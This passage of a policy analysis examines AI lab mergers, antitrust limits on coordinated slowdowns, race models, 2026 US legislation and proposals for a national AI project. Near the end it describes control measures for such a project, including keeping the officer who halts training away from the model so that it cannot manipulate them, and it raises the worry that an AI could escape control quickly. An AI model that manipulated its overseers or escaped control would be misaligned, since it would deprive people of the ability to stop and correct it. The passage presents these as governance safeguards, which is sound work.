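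AT&T's telephone monopoly helped to pay for its research arm, Bell Labs, which worked on transistors, lasers and solar cells. The first of two government interventions, a settlement in 1956, left the company whole but made it license its existing patents, more than 7,800 of them, without royalties. Corrigan cites research that found a 15 per cent increase in follow-on innovation outside telecoms, much of it from small and medium-sized firms. Former Bell Labs employees could now start companies based on their work on transistors, and the American semiconductor industry grew partly out of these companies.

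The second settlement, reached in 1982, led to AT&T's breakup in 1984. Long-distance calls became cheaper, customers had a wider choice of equipment, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent to about half by the mid-1990s. Bell Labs lost the secure income that had supported its basic research. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of the equipment maker Lucent, whose sales collapsed when the telecoms boom ended a few years later. The French company Alcatel merged with Lucent in 2006, and Finland's Nokia bought the combined firm in 2016. The United States now has no maker of mobile networks on the scale of Huawei.

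Supporters of champions blame the breakup for that loss. It probably contributed, but Lucent failed more than fifteen years later, after AT&T had chosen to spin it off and the market had crashed. Innovation across the industry also seems to have increased. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer estimate that telecoms patenting by American inventors rose by about a fifth after the breakup, mostly at companies outside the old Bell System.

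Bell Labs is also a poor model for a merged AI lab. AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could recover research costs through telephone charges, and a 1956 settlement required it to share its inventions. A private AI champion would have neither the guaranteed income nor the duty to share unless the government established them. The settlement suggests that a country can keep a large laboratory and still spread the laboratory's ideas if the government requires it to share them.

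### Consolidation without a merger

Labs can lose some of their independence without anyone buying them. Training needs so much computing power that a lab without its own data centres has to find a partner, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2024. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, in cash and cloud credits. According to Corrigan, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, received an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in its products, and was to take 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment and 49 per cent after that. The companies have since loosened these terms, but Microsoft still owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in 2025.

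Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, although Google builds competing models. If Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, it would get back 14 cents of every dollar of profit it lost to Anthropic, so it would have less incentive to compete even if it had no control over the company. The US guidelines list this as a concern, along with the influence a shareholder may have and the secrets it may learn. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the European draft also treated minority stakes as a possible source of harm. R Street, however, thinks that investments by large firms may help the start-ups that later displace them.

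Regulators have mostly studied partnerships between AI labs and large cloud companies without stopping them. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that the partnerships could lock labs in to one cloud provider and expose sensitive information. Britain's competition authority looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and decided that none was a merger it could review. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the DOJ at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

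A company can also hire a rival's staff without buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a small developer of general models, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger because the team and its know-how had moved together, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The FTC also opened an inquiry. The same reasoning could lead regulators to block one leading lab from hiring most of another's researchers. It would be much harder to apply if the researchers left a few at a time, and no regulator could order them to go back.

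Government contracts can favour one lab without any transaction between companies, so merger law doesn't apply to them. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop some limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. Contracts of $200 million are small next to what the labs earn from private customers. Access to secret data, scarce electricity or federal land for data centres could be worth far more, and a government could grant these to one lab without review by a competition authority.

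## Common rules for separate firms as an alternative to merger

A government can also keep its labs separate and make them all slow down together. In Gan's model of the domestic race, holding three labs to the best common research share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, as much as replacing them with a single lab. The labs would keep their owners, staff and products, and could still compete for customers. But someone has to write and enforce the rule, and American companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law.

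### One careful lab among three

A lab could slow down on its own, without a rule. The table shows the effect in Gan's model, where all three labs start at a research share of 50 per cent.

| Research share adopted | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

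Restraint by one lab alone achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule achieves at the same share. A fairly loose rule is also worth having, as the bottom row shows. Holding all three labs to 10 per cent lowers the risk about as much as merging three labs into two, which brings it to 53 per cent.

Under the model's equations, if one lab alone slows to 0.06 per cent, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent, and its expected payoff falls by a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the world is safer and one competitor has almost dropped out. If all three labs slowed to 0.06 per cent, each lab's expected payoff would more than triple. A company can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still be sincere when it asks the government to slow every company.

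A joint promise would be hard to keep without enforcement. If two labs stayed at 0.06 per cent and the third went up to 5 per cent, the third could expect to earn about 70 per cent more than if it kept the promise. The risk would rise from 6 to 19 per cent, and would rise further once the other two noticed and sped up. An enforcer would have to know how each lab uses its chips and be able to tell capability research from safety research and customer work.

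Small acts of restraint can even backfire. When $N$ evenly matched labs are racing and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value of the business that each lab ends up with anyway. In the calibration the prize is three times that value, so a single rival would ease off, two rivals wouldn't respond, and three would want to speed up. Voluntary restraint therefore works better when there are fewer labs, and a country might want some consolidation as well as a common rule.

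A foreign follower limits how strict the rule can be, just as it limits how slow a merged lab can be. If the research share falls below about 0.85 per cent, the home side eventually loses its lead.

### More safety work without a speed limit

Governments may find it easier to require safety work than to slow progress. Gan models such a requirement by raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety research from 5 to 25 per cent. If the labs kept their research share at 50 per cent, the model's equations imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 per cent. But with less danger left to remove, each month of delay reduces the risk by less, so the labs race harder. They raise their research share to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

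Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would be 63 per cent. But the labs speed up in response, and the risk ends at 66 per cent.

The model probably exaggerates this response. A lab that puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research has none left for customers. A real lab needs revenue from customers, so it would have to take some of the computing power for extra safety work from capability research, which would slow it down. Even in the model, the labs' response cancels only about a quarter of the benefit.

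### Publishing every discovery

Labs could also lose their reason to race if none could get ahead. Gan considers a form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all work from the same frontier. A discovery then brings every lab equally closer to the finish and leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged. It also makes every lab's models more dangerous, including those of the lab that made it, so no lab can leave part of the added risk to others. Without the contest or the hazard externality, the labs slow down without being told to, reaching the coordinated pace of 0.06 per cent on average.

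In practice, publication would fall short of this. If a lab could keep its findings to itself for three months, the head start would improve its odds against a rival by about 25 per cent, and some of the racing would return. Labs could also withhold their best research. The model also assumes that the commercial prize stays as large, but a lab that gives away its discoveries may earn too little to pay for the next ones.

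Foreign rivals are a bigger problem, and Gan leaves them out. Anything that American labs published would reach Chinese labs on the same day. In the companion model of a foreign follower, most of the follower's early progress already comes from the leader's knowledge. Sharing findings only among American companies would avoid this in principle, but thousands of employees would have access, and one spy or careless engineer could leak them. Labs could more safely publish only their safety research, which would make everyone's models less dangerous but wouldn't stop the race.

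### Restraint without a rule

Two firms that watch each other may slow down with neither a rule nor an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their firms can race, or keep pace with a rising safety threshold and so avoid the risk of disaster. As long as no disaster occurs, firm $i$ with capability $A_i$ and a rival at $A_j$ earns

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

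A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$.

In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level advance together as the threshold rises. If one is ahead, it gives up its lead in exchange for safety by holding back while the other races to catch up.

Suppose a year of full-speed development adds 30 per cent to a firm's profit, the rival's progress takes away 20 per cent, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the threshold's pace, each gives up about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. If only one slows, it gives up 15 points, because its rival keeps taking its customers at full speed.

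If the yearly risk above the threshold is constant, both firms race when it is below 5 per cent. When it is above 15 per cent, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead would rather slow down even if its rival never does. Between 5 and 15 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The racing equilibrium persists in that middle range because neither firm can end the race alone. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so when the firms are level and only one slows, the risk stays the same. A firm that is slightly ahead can reduce the danger by slowing, but if its rival will race regardless, this lasts only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows and then resumes racing earns 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout.

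Firms that want to pace also have to start in time. With a risk of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, firms that have overshot the threshold stop and wait only if safety research can catch up within about 3.2 years; otherwise they keep racing.

Firms can keep pacing despite some secrecy, and they can tolerate more of it when the danger is greater. By the paper's formulas, at a risk of 6 per cent the firms keep pacing only if each can see the other's progress within about a year. At 10 per cent they can tolerate a delay of almost six years. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, these limits would be a tenth as long, and the first would be about five weeks. For comparison, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, such as the research group METR,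 could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

The model has only two firms, and both know how large the danger is. If one lab put the yearly risk at 3 per cent and another at 20, the first would race and the second would have to decide how to respond. The labs might settle such a disagreement by talking, but competition law restricts what competitors can agree on.

### What competitors may agree

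Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering arguments about their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing whether an agreement does more good than harm to competition.

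A joint pause restricts output, so a court might hold it illegal without asking whether it prevented a disaster. The labs could reply that judges have little experience with such agreements, and that courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to unfamiliar arrangements. They did so for sports leagues, whose members must agree on rules before they can sell any games.

But the rule of reason might not protect them. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence, since the Sherman Act doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is dangerous. A lab defending a pause would make much the same argument.

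The legal risk depends on how a pause comes about. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which other labs pause similar work after one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| How the labs come to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract with one another | Considerable, and perhaps illegal *per se* |
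| Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure elsewhere | Real, though objective tests might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires it | None |

The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe belongs in the first row if each firm slows only because it sees the other slowing. If the firms arranged it in a phone call, it could belong in the second row.

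Companies can already reduce some of the antitrust risk of working together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, they owe successful plaintiffs only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Labs could use the act for a joint safety laboratory but not for an agreed pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The act also protects organisations that set technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

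A company can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these reviews often take months, while a newly discovered weakness in a model may need a response within days. The agencies can work faster, and in 2020 they promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within a week. Even a quick letter wouldn't stop a state or a private company from suing.

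The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection against antitrust claims. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, the government can invite companies to form a voluntary agreement, and those that follow it gain a legal defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. Labs could pause together under such an agreement without a new law, but only if the president believed that slowing down would help defend the country.

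### The dispute of 2026

The Trump administration began the year content with the number of competing AI firms. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

The attempt to exempt the labs from antitrust law began before their leaders publicly called for a slowdown. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Congressional Record*, 2026). One part would let companies exchange information and help one another to deal with serious AI security risks, including weapons development, theft by a hostile state and the loss of human control over a system. The other part would let them coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development,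 training or release of AI to reduce such risks, if they first notified the attorney general. In the House, Representative Bob Latta offered the same exemption for coordinated delays in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

On 23 July Schiff and Banks (2026) introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senator Schiff's office (2026) emphasised China in its *One Pager* on the bill. The White House had accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

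Five days later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In September Amodei went further and called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. The proposal drew attention to the exemption, which would make a slowdown easier to carry out. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow version of the exemption in the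 defence bill earlier in the year.

The labs also face a class action that alleges an illegal agreement to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to show an agreement. The plaintiffs would therefore need evidence that the labs had agreed to something, and public statements that everyone should slow down are weak evidence. The law also allows companies to lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. A private understanding about release dates or the size of training runs would be much more damaging to the labs' defence.

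The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. Gan describes four layers of controls that each company is supposed to put in place:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
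2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs have as much reason to race as before, and the audits can reduce risk only by making safety work more extensive or more effective. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each lab choose its pace.

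The audits might help more in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they showed each lab how far its rivals' unreleased AI models had advanced. But the Accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature doesn't guarantee that the arrangement is legal. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies said federal officials had encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

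Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects a company from competitors. The administration objected to letting the companies slow down together, though in April it had promised to help companies work together against distillation.

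In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should let the government block risky training, and that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. By 4 December Congress had not passed any of the three major bills on frontier AI, and the separate antitrust bill doesn't seem to have advanced either. The American Institute of Physics' policy tracker page on that bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after introduction for either the Senate version or the House version, which has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

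### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that uncertainty about the law stops cooperation that almost everyone would welcome. A Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors cites the example of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that distillation had helped to shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts and queries, so they would catch more by sharing information. Yet Meserole said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all.

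Some useful measures also require companies to hold back together. Releasing a model only to trusted customers keeps its abilities from Chinese labs for a while, but achieves little if a competitor sells a similar model to anyone. Similarly, a lab that gave the government 90 days to examine a new model, instead of the 30 that Trump's order asks for, would lose two months to rivals that didn't. An agreement among the labs would remove that disadvantage, but it would look much like an illegal restriction of output.

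Congress has passed a similar law before. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, partly because the announcement didn't bind private plaintiffs, and in 2015 Congress exempted this sharing from antitrust law. The exemption may not have legalised much, but it made the law clear enough for company lawyers to approve cooperation quickly.

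Under the new bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to keep what it learned from being used for other purposes. The DOJ could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

An exemption could also make promises easier to enforce. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if labs agreed today to pause, they would have little recourse against one that cheated. With an exemption, they might be able to sign a contract with inspections and financial penalties. These would reduce the temptation to speed up, which undermines voluntary pledges in Gan's model.

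### The case against it

A slowdown can be profitable even when it does nothing for safety. If three labs each spent $4 billion a year on computing for research and agreed to halve it, together they would save $6 billion a year, and none would fall behind the others. Customers would wait longer for better models. The labs might sincerely believe that they were preventing a catastrophe, and a judge would find it hard to separate that motive from the wish to save money.

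AI labs could agree on a modest level of safety work and stop trying to outdo one another, much as American carmakers were accused of doing with pollution controls. The carmakers began working together on the controls in the 1950s and shared their patents. In 1969 the DOJ alleged that they had used the arrangement to delay the equipment by agreeing not to compete in developing or installing it. They settled without admitting the charge.

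The wording of the July amendment leaves some room for abuse. It explicitly bars companies from using its information-sharing provision to fix prices or divide markets, but it doesn't repeat this ban for coordinated delays. Companies planning a delay have to notify the attorney general but don't need permission, and the public would have no right to see the notice. A start-up harmed by the delay might not learn about it until much later. The companies would still have to prove their purpose if someone sued, but by then the start-up might have run out of money.

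Other critics doubt that labs need an exemption. Just Security accepts that existing law probably permits some sharing of information about AI risks, and labs do cooperate. Felstead recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Clear guidance from antitrust agencies might give lawyers enough confidence to approve more cooperation, and several free-market groups have asked for it. But guidance would do little to enable a joint pause, because agencies can't change what the Sherman Act prohibits.

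A law that sets the pace of AI development would have a clear advantage over an antitrust exemption for slowing the race. It would bind labs that preferred not to join, including any founded later, and companies wouldn't break antitrust rules by obeying it. The terms would also be public, whereas under an exemption the labs would write them. The large labs might still shape such a law to burden smaller competitors, which is what Sacks means by regulatory capture. Congress could limit this by applying the law only to companies that train the most powerful models. An exemption remains more useful for problems that change from week to week, such as distillation, because legislators couldn't write rules fast enough.

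## Proposals to pool the labs into one national project

Some people think no rules for separate companies will be enough, because the most advanced AI will matter as much to national defence as nuclear weapons do. They expect or want the US government to combine the leading labs' researchers and chips in one project. Others use similar language, including the name "Manhattan Project", for plans that would leave every lab independent.

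### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea widely known in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the fourth essay, *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will take charge of developing superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. He thinks regulation is too slow when the situation may change every week. He also thinks elected governments should command such a powerful technology, as they command the military.

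Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the program's stated aim of "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI.

The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of AI. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers, about how a national project might work.

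In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first.

| Proposal | What it would pool | Who would own and direct it | What would happen to the labs | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Core researchers, chips and allied countries' resources | A joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, under government command | They merge, more or less voluntarily, and later sell civilian products | Beat authoritarian states, then limit other countries' projects |
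| US-China Commission | Public money and priority access to supplies | Private companies with long-term government contracts | They stay separate | Reach AGI before China |
| Harris and Harris | AI research, at new secure sites | The Department of Energy supervises and companies do the work | They become partners, and their investors share the profits | Delay China, secure American research, then extend the lead |
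| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's help with another project | Whoever runs the other project | OpenAI stops competing | Avoid a late race with no time for safety |

Despite its name, the Commission's programme is one of the least centralised proposals. The Commission asked Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and to give AI supplies the highest priority rating used for defence orders. The government could do both for five labs at once, and they would then keep racing each other with more money.

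Aschenbrenner would go much further. He thinks the labs would probably work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, without researchers becoming soldiers or civil servants. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. Allied countries would join, as Britain joined the American nuclear programme in the Second World War. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

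Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such a forecast helps bring about the dangerous world it describes by persuading people to see AI as a matter of national defence. By late 2026 the government had set up some oversight of the labs but had not merged them, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

Harris and Harris think the project should start by trying to slow China down, including through offensive operations against Chinese AI programmes. It should then secure American research, and only after that push ahead with superintelligence. They also want to keep open the option of not building it if nobody can control it. The national security people they interviewed didn't take cooperation with China seriously.

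The Charter's promise is hard to apply. Its typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the Charter leaves the details to later agreements and doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is careful enough. A lab that thinks it is level with its rivals has no project to join, so the promise has the least effect in a close race. OpenAI would also have to avoid making an illegal agreement with a competitor.

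More people called for state control in 2026, for varied reasons. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" shouldn't control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who thinks AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. After readers read the column as a plea to rescue the companies, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted to expropriate them.

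Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a form of consolidation that wouldn't need a government. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees in the autumn of 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need to train models.

### Programmes that leave the labs separate

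The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a national AI project but doesn't pool the frontier labs. It connects AI, supercomputers and the government's national laboratories to speed up science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy leads the project and that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it.

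In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The mission mostly pays scientists to use AI, and the frontier labs keep competing to build the models, though US officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

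Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is another model. In 2020 the government supported six vaccine candidates based on three technologies, and paid to manufacture doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The companies stayed separate and kept their products. The economist Sebastien Laye proposes a version for AI in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). The government would define a goal, such as AI that does ten years of AI research in one, and set tests for it. It would also coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and fund a few riskier projects in public laboratories and start-ups.

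In *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, an earlier column in the Washington Examiner, Laye argues that public money should go to research that commercial labs neglect, such as new kinds of algorithms. This would add variety, whereas merging the labs might reduce it.

Laye draws on a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because private companies lead the field and employ its specialists. He concludes that a new Manhattan Project isn't feasible, but the opinions of eleven people aren't enough to establish that.

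Warp Speed also made it less important to finish first, because the government bought vaccines from several companies. If the government promised contracts to every AI lab that met a safety standard, a lab would lose less by finishing a few months late. In Gan's model of the domestic race, all the labs slow down when a head start matters less, even without a merger. A programme that rewarded only the first lab to reach AGI would speed them up.

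The government can also gain control gradually. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), Trump said in June that the government might buy stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. The government set a precedent in 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

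Small government stakes in every lab could weaken competition, as shared investors may do among the Chinese labs. But the stakes would give the government a financial reason to want the labs to grow quickly.

In October, Trump chose four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but the government can still use its other powers to pressure companies. One of the four, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, has vowed to impose export controls on labs that don't cooperate, according to The Information.

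Even these looser forms of control have opponents. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs.

### From contracts to a merged project

A president who wanted a single project would probably start with contracts, because the government can already buy research from private companies. It could offer the labs money, electricity and protection from spies if they formed a joint venture. Each lab's board would have to agree, and a lab that refused could carry on alone. Competition authorities would also have to allow the venture.

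The next step would be to pressure labs that refused. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act. The act can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and it gives the president some control over the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government sent most advanced chips to its own project, other labs would remain private but couldn't train new frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act allows this, but notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

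The act wouldn't let the president take the companies. The original 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress.

A compulsory merger would therefore almost certainly need legislation. Congress would have to authorise the takeover, exempt it from competition law and pay for it. Harris and Harris recommend funding that doesn't expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes can't halt the project. They doubt that politicians would vote for enough money before a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, and they fear that by then it would be too late to build secure facilities.

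The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In the subtitle of his second article, Ackerman proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", which no court would accept. If the leading labs were together worth $1 trillion, an invented figure, buying them would take more than half of what Congress can freely allocate in a year, not including the cost of chips for the project.

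The parties would also disagree about the price. When the United States took control of its railways during the First World War, it paid the owners based on their average income over three earlier years, and it returned the railways in 1920. Past income would be a poor guide for AI labs, because investors value them for the profits they might make in the future. Google's AI division would be even harder to value, since it shares chips and staff with the company's other businesses.

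Harris and Harris would avoid much of the initial cost by letting private investors keep funding the work. If the project developed a model it could safely sell, investors would receive the profits, perhaps divided according to each lab's value when they merged. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which bring investors little return. But investors who earn money only from sales would want the project to release models quickly, so this arrangement would keep some of the commercial pressure that a merger is supposed to remove.

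The government can buy a company but can't force its employees to stay. Those who joined a project in a remote, guarded location would have to give up city life, accept surveillance and perhaps hand over their phones for inspection. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept these conditions because they see their work as a calling. Some might instead found new companies or move abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the project would need British cooperation to include many of its researchers.

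Foreign staff pose a further problem. A senior researcher at a leading American lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad and many were Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris want the project to expand a scheme that gives foreign scientists limited access to national laboratories. They also want background checks faster than the government's, and an executive order that lets labs dismiss people who fail them.

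The project could lose much of its talent if its checks were strict. Suppose that half of a 300-person team were born abroad, that a third of that half failed the checks, and that a tenth of the remaining 250 people refused to move. The project would lose 50 people to the checks and 25 to the move, a quarter of the team. It might lose more if researchers who passed left in protest at how their colleagues were treated.

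Finally, the government would have to decide what to do with products already on sale. Schools, hospitals and businesses that use the labs' models every day would lose their service if the project took all the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, about 40 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing went to serving customers, so continuing to serve them would keep a large part of the chips out of the project.

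The project could leave existing models with private companies and take over only the development of stronger ones. Aschenbrenner expects something similar in the long run. He cites Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology for its 707 airliner. But until the project released a new model, customers would be using old ones while foreign labs kept improving theirs. Lost revenue would make the project more dependent on public money.

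### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national AI project safer if a government creates one, and takes no position on whether it should. She based her proposals partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many she interviewed, so we can't tell how widely they supported each proposal.

| Feature | How it would work | Existing model for it |
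|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after large increases in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | The CRITIC system for urgent intelligence messages |
| Emergency protocols | Staff can stop training at once, and it resumes only with evidence that it is safe | The cable that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it |
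| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts approves or rejects the riskiest steps | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for individual federal programmes |
| Verification project | A separate team develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | The joint US–Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests in 1988 |
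| Intelligence and scenario planning | An office outside the project tracks rivals and prepares for crises, such as stolen models or an attempted coup | American plans for nuclear war |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work | No close precedent |

A dedicated channel can speed up reporting. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes letting researchers raise concerns anonymously through a representative and protecting them from retaliation.

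The emergency protocols matter most when someone notices a danger in the middle of training. Even a junior researcher could ask for an immediate halt, which a designated senior colleague would carry out. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model couldn't manipulate them. Within an hour, the researcher might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt.

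Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that this gives a saboteur an easy way to delay the project. She thinks requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage, and that the remaining risk is worth taking if an AI could escape control very quickly.

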